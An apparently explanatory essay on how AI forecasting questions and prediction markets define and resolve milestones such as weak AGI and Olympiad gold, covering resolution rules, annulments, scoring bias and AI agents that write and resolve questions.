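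When a question requires several tests, a separate question about one of them can show how much the others matter. In October 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) was 10 May 2029. The median for general AI, which requires a similar test and three others, was four years later. Some of that gap may come from differences between the forecasters, since only 175 people had answered the narrower question. The weak question's median was October 2027, a year and a half earlier than the median for the Turing test alone. Its forecasters must either have had a much easier Turing test in mind or been more optimistic about AI.

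### Waiting for somebody to run the test

Resolving the question also depends on whether anybody attempts the test. The Loebner Prize last used judges in 2018 and held its final contest in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed as "Ambiguous", without an answer. The question on weakly general AI can still be resolved because it accepts an equivalent test, but somebody has to organize one.

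A system could also fail the SAT rule because of its training data, however good it is at mathematics. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* bet that every current language model has SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and that nobody will remove them to satisfy Metaculus. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies rarely publish their training data.

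A commenter in *Is weakly general AI already possible* says that if OpenAI could already build a qualifying system, most of the remaining uncertainty would be about when OpenAI or a similar company would find it worthwhile to build one.

Two forecasters could give the same date while disagreeing about what AI can do now. Suppose one believes that today's best system could pass everything and that there is a 55% chance each year that somebody will prove it. Counting from late October 2026, this forecaster's median is early September 2027. The other believes that no current system could pass, but that one will be able to by September 2027 and its developers will demonstrate it at once. Both forecasts agree with the Metaculus median.

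A forecast of when a system will be *capable* of passing a test doesn't depend on anyone holding the test. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that by 2030 somebody would develop a system capable of passing an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. Resolving such a forecast without a test requires someone to judge what an untested system could do.

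The distribution behind the Metaculus median suggests that some forecasters are waiting for an existing system to be recognized as weakly general AI. In late October 2026, a quarter of the community's probability was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of this may come from forecasts that people hadn't updated, but some forecasters may expect Metaculus to eventually backdate the answer, as the rules of the Manifold market allow.

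A delay would also distort questions that depend on this one. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median forecast in October 2026 was 28. If the count starts when the weak AGI question resolves, and nobody tests a system on the Atari game until late 2029, the measured gap could shrink by about two years without superintelligence arriving any sooner.

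### The stricter checklist

Metaculus's question about general AI has tests that only some people could pass. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of its criteria. The Turing test lasts two hours and allows images and audio, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car. Of the other two tests, one requires an average of at least 90% on MMLU and one covers programming.

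80,000 Hours considers this list both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system that could do remote office jobs or help with research might still fail to build the car. It is too lenient because none of the tests involves long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. These errors push the date in opposite directions, so readers can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a few years.

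A tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, put a 76% chance on the question being too weak. The market will resolve after the Metaculus question does, based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

Forecasts with similar criteria are also sometimes reported as having the same ones. In a table comparing forecasts, 80,000 Hours says that the XPT's superforecasters used the same definition as Metaculus. But Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute list *Montezuma's Revenge* among the XPT's criteria in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060, at a time when Metaculus's was 2040. Since the XPT's criteria didn't require a robot, doubts about robotics can't explain why the superforecasters' date was 20 years later.

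### Letting a person decide

A question can also be resolved by a person's judgment instead of a checklist. The Manifold market on reaching weak AGI by the end of 2025 was inspired by the Metaculus question, but its creator, Victor Li, said he would resolve it Yes if he believed AI qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He would use common sense to decide whether most experts agreed.

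Traders asked what this meant. One asked whether the market could resolve Yes if experts thought a system would pass the Loebner test but nobody had run the test. Another asked what would happen if experts called a system weak AGI although it definitely couldn't solve *Montezuma's Revenge*. Li, who was judging the outcome, repeated his general rule. He added that he expected AI to qualify but was betting play money on No because he doubted that industry experts would admit it.

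Some traders seem to have been answering a different question. One explained a bet on No by citing the Atari game and the "unified system" clause, although Li's rule didn't require either. At one point the price was 29%, but it combined traders' views about AI, experts and Li, and nobody could separate them.

The XPT's question about Bostrom has the same difficulty, though its judge is better known. Tournament participants also answered a follow-up survey with a stricter definition of AGI, which required cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation of society.

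| | Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | AGI by 2070, on the stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 20.5% | 13% |
| All experts | 45.5% | 25% |
| Domain experts | 46% | 20% |

Every group gave the second event a lower probability, although its deadline is 20 years later. Many participants probably expected Bostrom to accept something well short of full substitution. About 30 superforecasters and at most 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, while 78 superforecasters and 59 experts answered the survey, so some of the difference could come from who replied. The survey also had no rewards for accuracy. ChatGPT's release during the survey probably didn't cause the gap, since it gave people a reason to raise their estimates.

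A named judge may also die before the question's deadline. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, but he would be 127 that year.

### When a vote share became a probability

People can also disagree about what forecasters meant. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all five-day jobs of this kind, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

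The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, showed that the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made by then.

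A scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true, and a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Bouchard compares the predicted share to an election forecast, where an expected 55% of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose one panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The share they expect to choose "rapid" is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. Another panellist thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance but expects the panel to be slow to admit it, with 40% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 8% if it doesn't. This panellist also expects a 24% share, even though the two differ by 30 percentage points on the chance of rapid progress.

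One of the LEAP report's authors defended the design by arguing that forecasters can be scored on their predictions of a vote even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a related method, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements. The difficulty of scoring predictions about the scenarios themselves is a good reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't justify reporting the answers as probabilities.

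The institute agreed to add the "best match" qualification, and by 2 December 2025 it had also corrected the second error. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This matches the survey's wording, but the institute can't determine how each respondent read the question. The scenarios were several pages long, and at least one respondent later said that he had misread it. The 23% average may therefore include some answers meant as ordinary probabilities.

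Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already close to AGI and could lead people to expect too much. The report's author replied that some respondents had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The software part of the scenario now looks modest given how quickly METR's time horizon has grown, although METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a later study by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), used similar scenarios but asked for probabilities directly. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. In LEAP, the average expert expected 72% of panellists to choose one of those two scenarios. The respondents were different, so the 11-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the wording.

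### An early date for a weak test

Good Judgment made a different complaint about LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026. Panellists had predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting.

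Good Judgment objected that many superforecasters had chosen an early date because they thought the test was poor. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of those questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement. Several systems also take the test every two weeks, so one could pass by luck. If each round had an independent 2% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one in a year would be 41%.

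The complaint is partly about emphasis, since the blog post did say that people debated the achievement's significance, and the full report explained why. Good Judgment also sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But its main point is sound. Someone who expects AI to pass a test soon may have a high opinion of AI or a low opinion of the test, and readers can't tell which from the date alone.

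The argument resumed in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that AI keeps improving while the human score stays fixed at its 2024 level.

### Checklists against judges

The best argument for a strict checklist is that everyone can see its faults in advance. Anyone can read the four tests for weakly general AI, decide that the Atari game is irrelevant and give the median less weight. Forecasters can also research each test without guessing how a judge will rule. A judge's mistakes may become apparent only when the question resolves, after people have made their forecasts.

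The best argument for using a judge is that nobody can list the right tests ten years ahead, but a judge in 2030 will know which abilities turned out to matter. In January 2020, pronoun puzzles and an Atari game were reasonable signs of general ability. But neither Metaculus list covers work that takes days or weeks, which many people now consider central to AGI.

Whether a checklist or a judge is the better way to resolve a forecast depends on how often each would be wrong. Suppose a reader wants to know whether AI will be able to do most remote jobs by a certain date, and starts at even odds. If a checklist gives the right answer 75% of the time, its result provides 0.19 bits of information about the reader's question. A judge who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits. If the checklist were right 90% of the time and the judge 75%, the checklist would provide 0.53 bits and the judge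 0.19.

Nobody can measure these error rates beforehand, but they probably change with the deadline. A checklist written this year should still be relevant in six months, so using a judge would add uncertainty for little benefit. Over 20 years, the checklist is likely to go out of date, but the judge may also lose interest, change their mind or die.

Most questions mix the two approaches. Metaculus's stricter question relies on the site's administrators to decide whether a Turing test was well designed. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its items so that a "resolution council" could decide them, because they would otherwise be too subjective for a site like Metaculus.

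In LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The definition required a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

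Even with this definition, the result is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI. That date assumes the panel agrees before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057. A footnote to the same announcement describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

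## How disputed and undecidable questions are settled

Someone has to apply a question's definition of AGI after the deadline, however carefully it was written, and some questions never get an answer. Bosse and colleagues say that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. They don't cite a source or explain how they calculated the figure, and neither does *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a summary from FutureSearch, the company they work for. The figure covers every subject, so the rate for AI questions could be higher or lower.

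Other questions get an answer that many forecasters think is wrong. What they can do about it depends on the site.

### Who gives the answer

| | Who answers first | How others can object | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The site's administrators | Tag the administrators in a comment | The administrators |
| Manifold | The question's creator | Report the answer to moderators | The creator, unless the answer is clearly wrong |
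| Polymarket | Anyone who posts a bond | Post an equal bond within two hours | Holders of a cryptocurrency, by vote |

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Its administrators follow the written text wherever they can, and the background information beside a question normally doesn't count. If two careful readers could reasonably understand the criteria differently, the administrators may annul the question, because one of those readers would otherwise get a bad score through no fault of their own. For the same reason, they are wary of clarifying a question that has been open for a long time. Complaints about unclear criteria need stronger evidence if they are first raised after a question has closed. The administrators can change a resolution if they find it was wrong given the information available at the time.

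According to *Question writing*, Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. This excludes most questions that require testing an AI system. For a few questions with unusually high potential impact, Metaculus appoints a "Resolution Council" of one or more people with the authority to decide the outcome. Metaculus can replace a member who is unavailable, so the resolution doesn't have to depend on one person remaining available.

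Manifold lets creators use their own judgement, so a question can be as subjective as whether its creator will enjoy something. Manifold tells its moderators to correct an answer if everyone agrees that it contradicts the criteria, but to leave it alone if the creator's reading can be defended, "even if poorly". When the creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators have to agree on an answer. If they can't, they cancel the market, which Manifold calls resolving it "N/A".

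One participant in *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a LessWrong forum discussion, thought that the average Manifold question was too vague and that Metaculus questions often resolved on a technicality, against what most people thought had happened. The participant added that if every site demanded as much precision as Metaculus, many people would not bother to ask questions.

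On Polymarket, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody disputes it within two hours, the market resolves and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first dispute leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. They have a day or two to debate and about two more days to vote.

Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains why these voters usually try to find the right answer. Voters on the losing side forfeit currency to the winners, so everyone wants to vote with the majority, and the truth is the most obvious answer for strangers to agree on. The currency is also worth more when people trust the votes.

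Voting can fail if voters come to expect a wrong answer to win. In early 2025, the United States and Ukraine seemed to agree on a minerals deal, which then fell through. Traders who had bet on Yes pushed for a vote when few people were paying attention. With two minutes left, a Polymarket employee recommended No, too late for most voters to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to match the vote, which ended 99% for Yes.

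Alexander considers this the only real breakdown among the well-known disputes he describes. Polymarket was resolving about a thousand markets a month at the time. The other disputes were mostly honest disagreements about unclear rules. For example, Polymarket had defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive meant to establish control over territory. When American forces bombed the country and captured its president, the market resolved No.

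### Why some questions have no good answer

A question can resolve No, or at a low score, because nobody attempted the task, as apparently happened with some of Metaculus's early AI questions. A result can also miss a formality, as when somebody met one question's technical requirements but did not submit the result to a journal, which the criteria also required. These questions had clear answers, so there was no reason to annul them, but the answers were misleading about what AI could do.

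Sometimes the institution that would settle a question disappears, as the Loebner Prize did. On Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), the median forecast from five forecasters was July 2031. Metaculus tries to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one, but no other contest can award a Loebner medal, so it resolved the question as "Ambiguous". A strictly literal reading might have led to "after 2100", to which the forecasters gave a 0.5% chance.

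A source can also still be published but stop measuring what a forecast question is about. The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion from medium to high, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the survey's organisers resolved the question as N/A, as Epoch AI reports.

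There was a case for resolving the persuasion question No, since OpenAI never raised the rating, and doing so would have changed how good the forecasts look. The survey's other three questions about risk ratings all resolved Yes, with median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65%. Their average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the persuasion question had resolved No, the average for all four would have been 0.233, slightly better than 0.25.

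Question writers can also be wrong about the present. One Metaculus question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature before 2026 that explained its news feed recommendations. The writer didn't know that the feature already existed when the question opened, so the question resolved as Ambiguous.

Sources make mistakes too, and sites differ on whether a later correction counts. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money, had a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. Under its criteria, the market would resolve when a major news source published the number. *The New York Times* published a preliminary figure within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi kept the first.

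The choice between a first result and a corrected one could also decide a question about AI. A yes/no question about OSWorld with a threshold of 70% would have resolved No on the first result recorded for the end of 2025 and Yes on the corrected one.

In the worst case, someone deliberately changes the source used to resolve a question. A Polymarket question about whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The market resolved Yes, the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute dismissed a staff member. A question that relies on a single AI leaderboard has the same weakness, since whoever runs the leaderboard can change the answer.

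Finally, the person responsible for resolving a question may never do so. In 2021, a researcher collected 259 AI questions from Metaculus. Afterwards, a man who had written many of the still unresolved questions said he intended to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but 18 months later he had not. Those 40 would have been about 15% of the collection.

### One Olympiad, several answers

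In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, OpenAI called the model an experimental research model and said it would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. A version of Google's Gemini also achieved a gold-medal score. According to Willison, neither model had used tools or the internet.

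People had been betting on this event for years, under rules that differed more than the headlines suggested.

| Question | What had to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on several olympiads | An AI wins gold before the end of 2025 | Yes |
| Manifold, on publicly accessible AI | An AI that outsiders could already use wins gold | No |
| Polymarket | Either of two named contests shows that an AI has won | Yes shares last traded at 0.1 cents |

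Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad by the end of 2025?* had the simplest rule. Polymarket's rules, which Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces, began similarly but named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad. Trading totaled about $1 million. A share that would pay $1 on a Yes ended at a tenth of a cent, so traders were almost certain of a No.

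The likely reason is that neither named contest had declared a winner. Years earlier, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had noted that the Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the first day of the Olympiad. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction resolve as false even though the ability existed. OpenAI's model could not have met the requirement because it was unreleased.

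Some traders noticed the difference in advance. A commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noted that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source AI. If so, the 40-point gap mostly reflected an expectation that the first AI to win gold would not be open-source, and averaging the two prices to better estimate AI's ability would have mixed answers to different questions.

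Polymarket used the same two sources for its 2026 question, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, and Yes shares traded at 82 cents at one point. Traders may have expected one of the contests to recognise a winner this time, or they may have bet based on the question's headline rather than its resolution rules.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) led to an argument over human help. Its creator resolved it No on 29 July because independent tests of public models had found none that came close to gold. A trader objected that a new paper seemed to show a public model doing much better, and that people needed time to try clever prompts.

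The creator replied that the paper's model had received hints. The solutions were now public, so it was hard to be sure researchers had not passed information to the model, even by accident. The creator offered a test of good faith. If somebody found a prompt that won gold with an existing model and also won gold, or nearly, on the 2026 problems, every Yes bettor would get twice what they would have won.

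Traders had a similar dispute on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold*. One trader, who admitted having a stake in the answer, said the paper gave small hints for two of the six problems. The trader argued that the result shouldn't count even without the hints, because nobody had published the software around the model before the Olympiad. People could have the same argument about a theorem a mathematician proves with an AI, unless the question specifies how much human guidance it allows.

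Letting the original forecasters decide was no simpler. In a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described his disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win Olympiad gold. Christiano put the chance at under 8% and Yudkowsky at over 16%. A reader turned the disagreement into a Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

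Christiano and Yudkowsky had described the event differently. Christiano required an AI built before the Olympiad, while Yudkowsky had also spoken of AI having the ability by the end of 2025. One trader thought a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them, but others disagreed. Christiano settled this by saying he would judge only on the 2025 Olympiad. On Manifold, another trader asked what would happen if Christiano or Yudkowsky said that AI companies had the ability but that their demonstrations might have been contaminated. Yudkowsky said only that he and Christiano would probably work out how the debate had ended and write it up.

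### Allowing for wrong answers

A forecaster who wants a good score has to predict the resolution, which may differ from what happens. Let *p* be the probability of the achievement, *a* the share of real achievements that resolve No, and *b* the share of failures that resolve Yes. Then

P(resolves Yes) = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose an achievement is 70% likely, 10% of real achievements resolve No, and 2% of failures resolve Yes. The chance of a Yes is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.636, so a careful forecaster should say 64%. On many AI questions, a real achievement is plausibly more likely to resolve No than a failure is to resolve Yes, because rules about journals, open-source code and named contests can more easily exclude a success than count a failure.

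With the same error rates, other forecasts change like this:

| Chance of the achievement | Chance that the question resolves Yes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8% |
| 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 64% |
| 95% | 86% |

Resolution errors lower high forecasts and raise very low ones. At 2%, just over half of the chance of a Yes comes from these errors, so a forecast about an unlikely breakthrough can largely reflect the chance that somebody will wrongly declare one.

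Forecasters have little reason to make this correction, because saying 70% when the chance of a Yes is 63.6% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.004. A reader who sees a published 64% therefore can't tell whether the forecasters think the achievement is 64% likely or 70% likely.

Wrong resolutions also make the result less informative. If the resolution were always right, it would remove all 0.88 bits of the forecaster's uncertainty about the achievement. With these error rates, it removes 0.58 bits on average, about a third less.

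The rates can be much higher than 10%. If Manifold's 70% was the right probability that any AI would win gold at the Olympiad, and the real-money price of 30% was the right probability of a Yes under stricter rules, then 57% of the possible successes would not have counted. Someone who wanted to know what AI could do would have learned little from the No, although someone interested in open-source AI would not call those exclusions errors.

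### How annulments distort forecasts and track records

Annulling a question often does harm, even though nobody gets a score. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* explains why. A market's creator could ask whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bet heavily on Yes. If aliens arrive, the creator wins. If they don't, the creator can say that the word "aliens" was ambiguous and cancel the market, so the people who correctly bet on No win nothing.

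The same thing can happen without cheating. Metaculus warns about questions that have a clear way to resolve Yes but no clear way to resolve No. Suppose 100 questions are each about an event with a 10% chance of happening. If every success resolves Yes and administrators annul 90% of the failures, ten questions resolve Yes, nine resolve No and 81 get no score. A forecaster who wants a good score should forecast 53%, the share of scored questions that resolve Yes, rather than 10%.

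If annulment is equally likely whatever happens, it doesn't affect the best forecast. It can still be unpleasant for traders, because when a market is annulled, or resolved "N/A", Manifold takes back profits they made by selling shares early. To limit abuse involving such profits, Manifold said creators would generally no longer be able to resolve markets N/A, according to an announcement quoted by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten. Only moderators and staff can do so now. Creators can instead resolve an unclear case to a percentage. If a creator resolves a market to 75%, each Yes share pays 75% of its full value.

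Annulments also bias track records if they remove surprising outcomes more often than expected ones. This is likely, since question writers write rules for the outcomes they can imagine. Suppose forecasters give a surprise a 20% chance on each of 100 questions, and exactly 20 surprises occur. Suppose administrators then annul 5% of the questions with expected outcomes and 20% of those with surprises. That is 8% of all the questions, the same as the estimate for Metaculus.

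| | All questions | After annulments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcomes | 80 | 76 |
| Surprises | 20 | 16 |
| Share that were surprises | 20% | 17.4% |
| Average Brier score | 0.160 | 0.144 |

The forecasters' average score improves by a tenth, although their forecasts are the same. They also seem slightly too cautious, because surprises make up only 17.4% of the scored questions. Overconfident forecasters who had put the chance of a surprise at 17% would seem almost perfectly calibrated.

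Overdue questions can also bias a record toward Yes, because an administrator can resolve a question Yes on the day the event happens, but someone has to come back after the deadline to resolve it No. Overdue yes/no questions would therefore probably resolve No more often than the rest. Among Metaculus's early yes/no questions on AI, those with a resolution had resolved Yes less often than the forecasts implied. If many of the 40 overdue questions were also yes/no questions, the full record would probably show even more clearly that forecasters had given Yes too high a probability.

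### AI that writes and resolves questions

Alexander suggests that language models could help with unclear rules, since they can write out pages of unlikely cases that would bore a person. Bosse and colleagues went further and used AI agents to both write and resolve questions.

The process started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. One agent searched the web and drafted up to seven questions from each text, and another added precise criteria. Other agents checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible for an AI to resolve, and rejected any without the top rating on all three. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained, all with deadlines between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

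In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 helped decide those. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled five.

An expert forecaster then carefully checked a random sample of 100 resolutions and found four errors. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions should have been annulled. The expert would have annulled three of the 100 in total, all because the necessary data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the other two each named a source that did not publish the data.

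From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment and that 4.9% of the system's resolutions are wrong. These estimates are slightly above the sample's own rates of 3% and 4% because the statistical method doesn't rely entirely on a small sample. The annulment rate could be from 1.1% to 8.4%, and the error rate from 1.6% to 9.8%.

Bosse and colleagues conclude that their AI-written questions match or exceed the quality of those on Metaculus. The evidence that they exceed it is weak, because the range for their annulment rate includes Metaculus's 8%. The AI-written questions also had less than three months for problems to emerge, while many Metaculus questions stay open for years. Other forecasters reviewed 149 of the AI-written questions without waiting for the results. They rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and called another 17% trivial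 or uninteresting.

The Gemini agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source, and would not have annulled any questions on their own. Most agents at the time also had trouble with search forms, pages that load as the user clicks, and long PDF documents. The hardest task was confirming that something obscure had not happened. For example, one question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no news of this and got the answer wrong, because a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the list stayed the same.

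Using the same model as forecaster and judge also risks biasing the scores. Gemini 3 Pro had the best forecasting score, a Brier score of 0.134 compared with 0.149 for GPT-5, and was also used for most of the judges. If it misinterpreted a question the same way in both roles, its wrong forecasts would be scored as correct. But this probably can't explain the whole lead. Even if 2% of the questions were resolved wrongly, all in Gemini's favour, and the two models' forecasts differed by 20 percentage points on those questions, Gemini would gain only 0.008 relative to GPT-5, about half of the gap.

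The time savings could be large, since the human expert took an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance, and checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. But Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions into 12 topics, and none of them was AI. Most of the questions were about laws, markets, courts and diplomacy, where official records or news reports usually give the answer. The error rates may be higher for questions about AI capabilities, where the answer can depend on whether a hint disqualifies a result or whether a company's own test counts.
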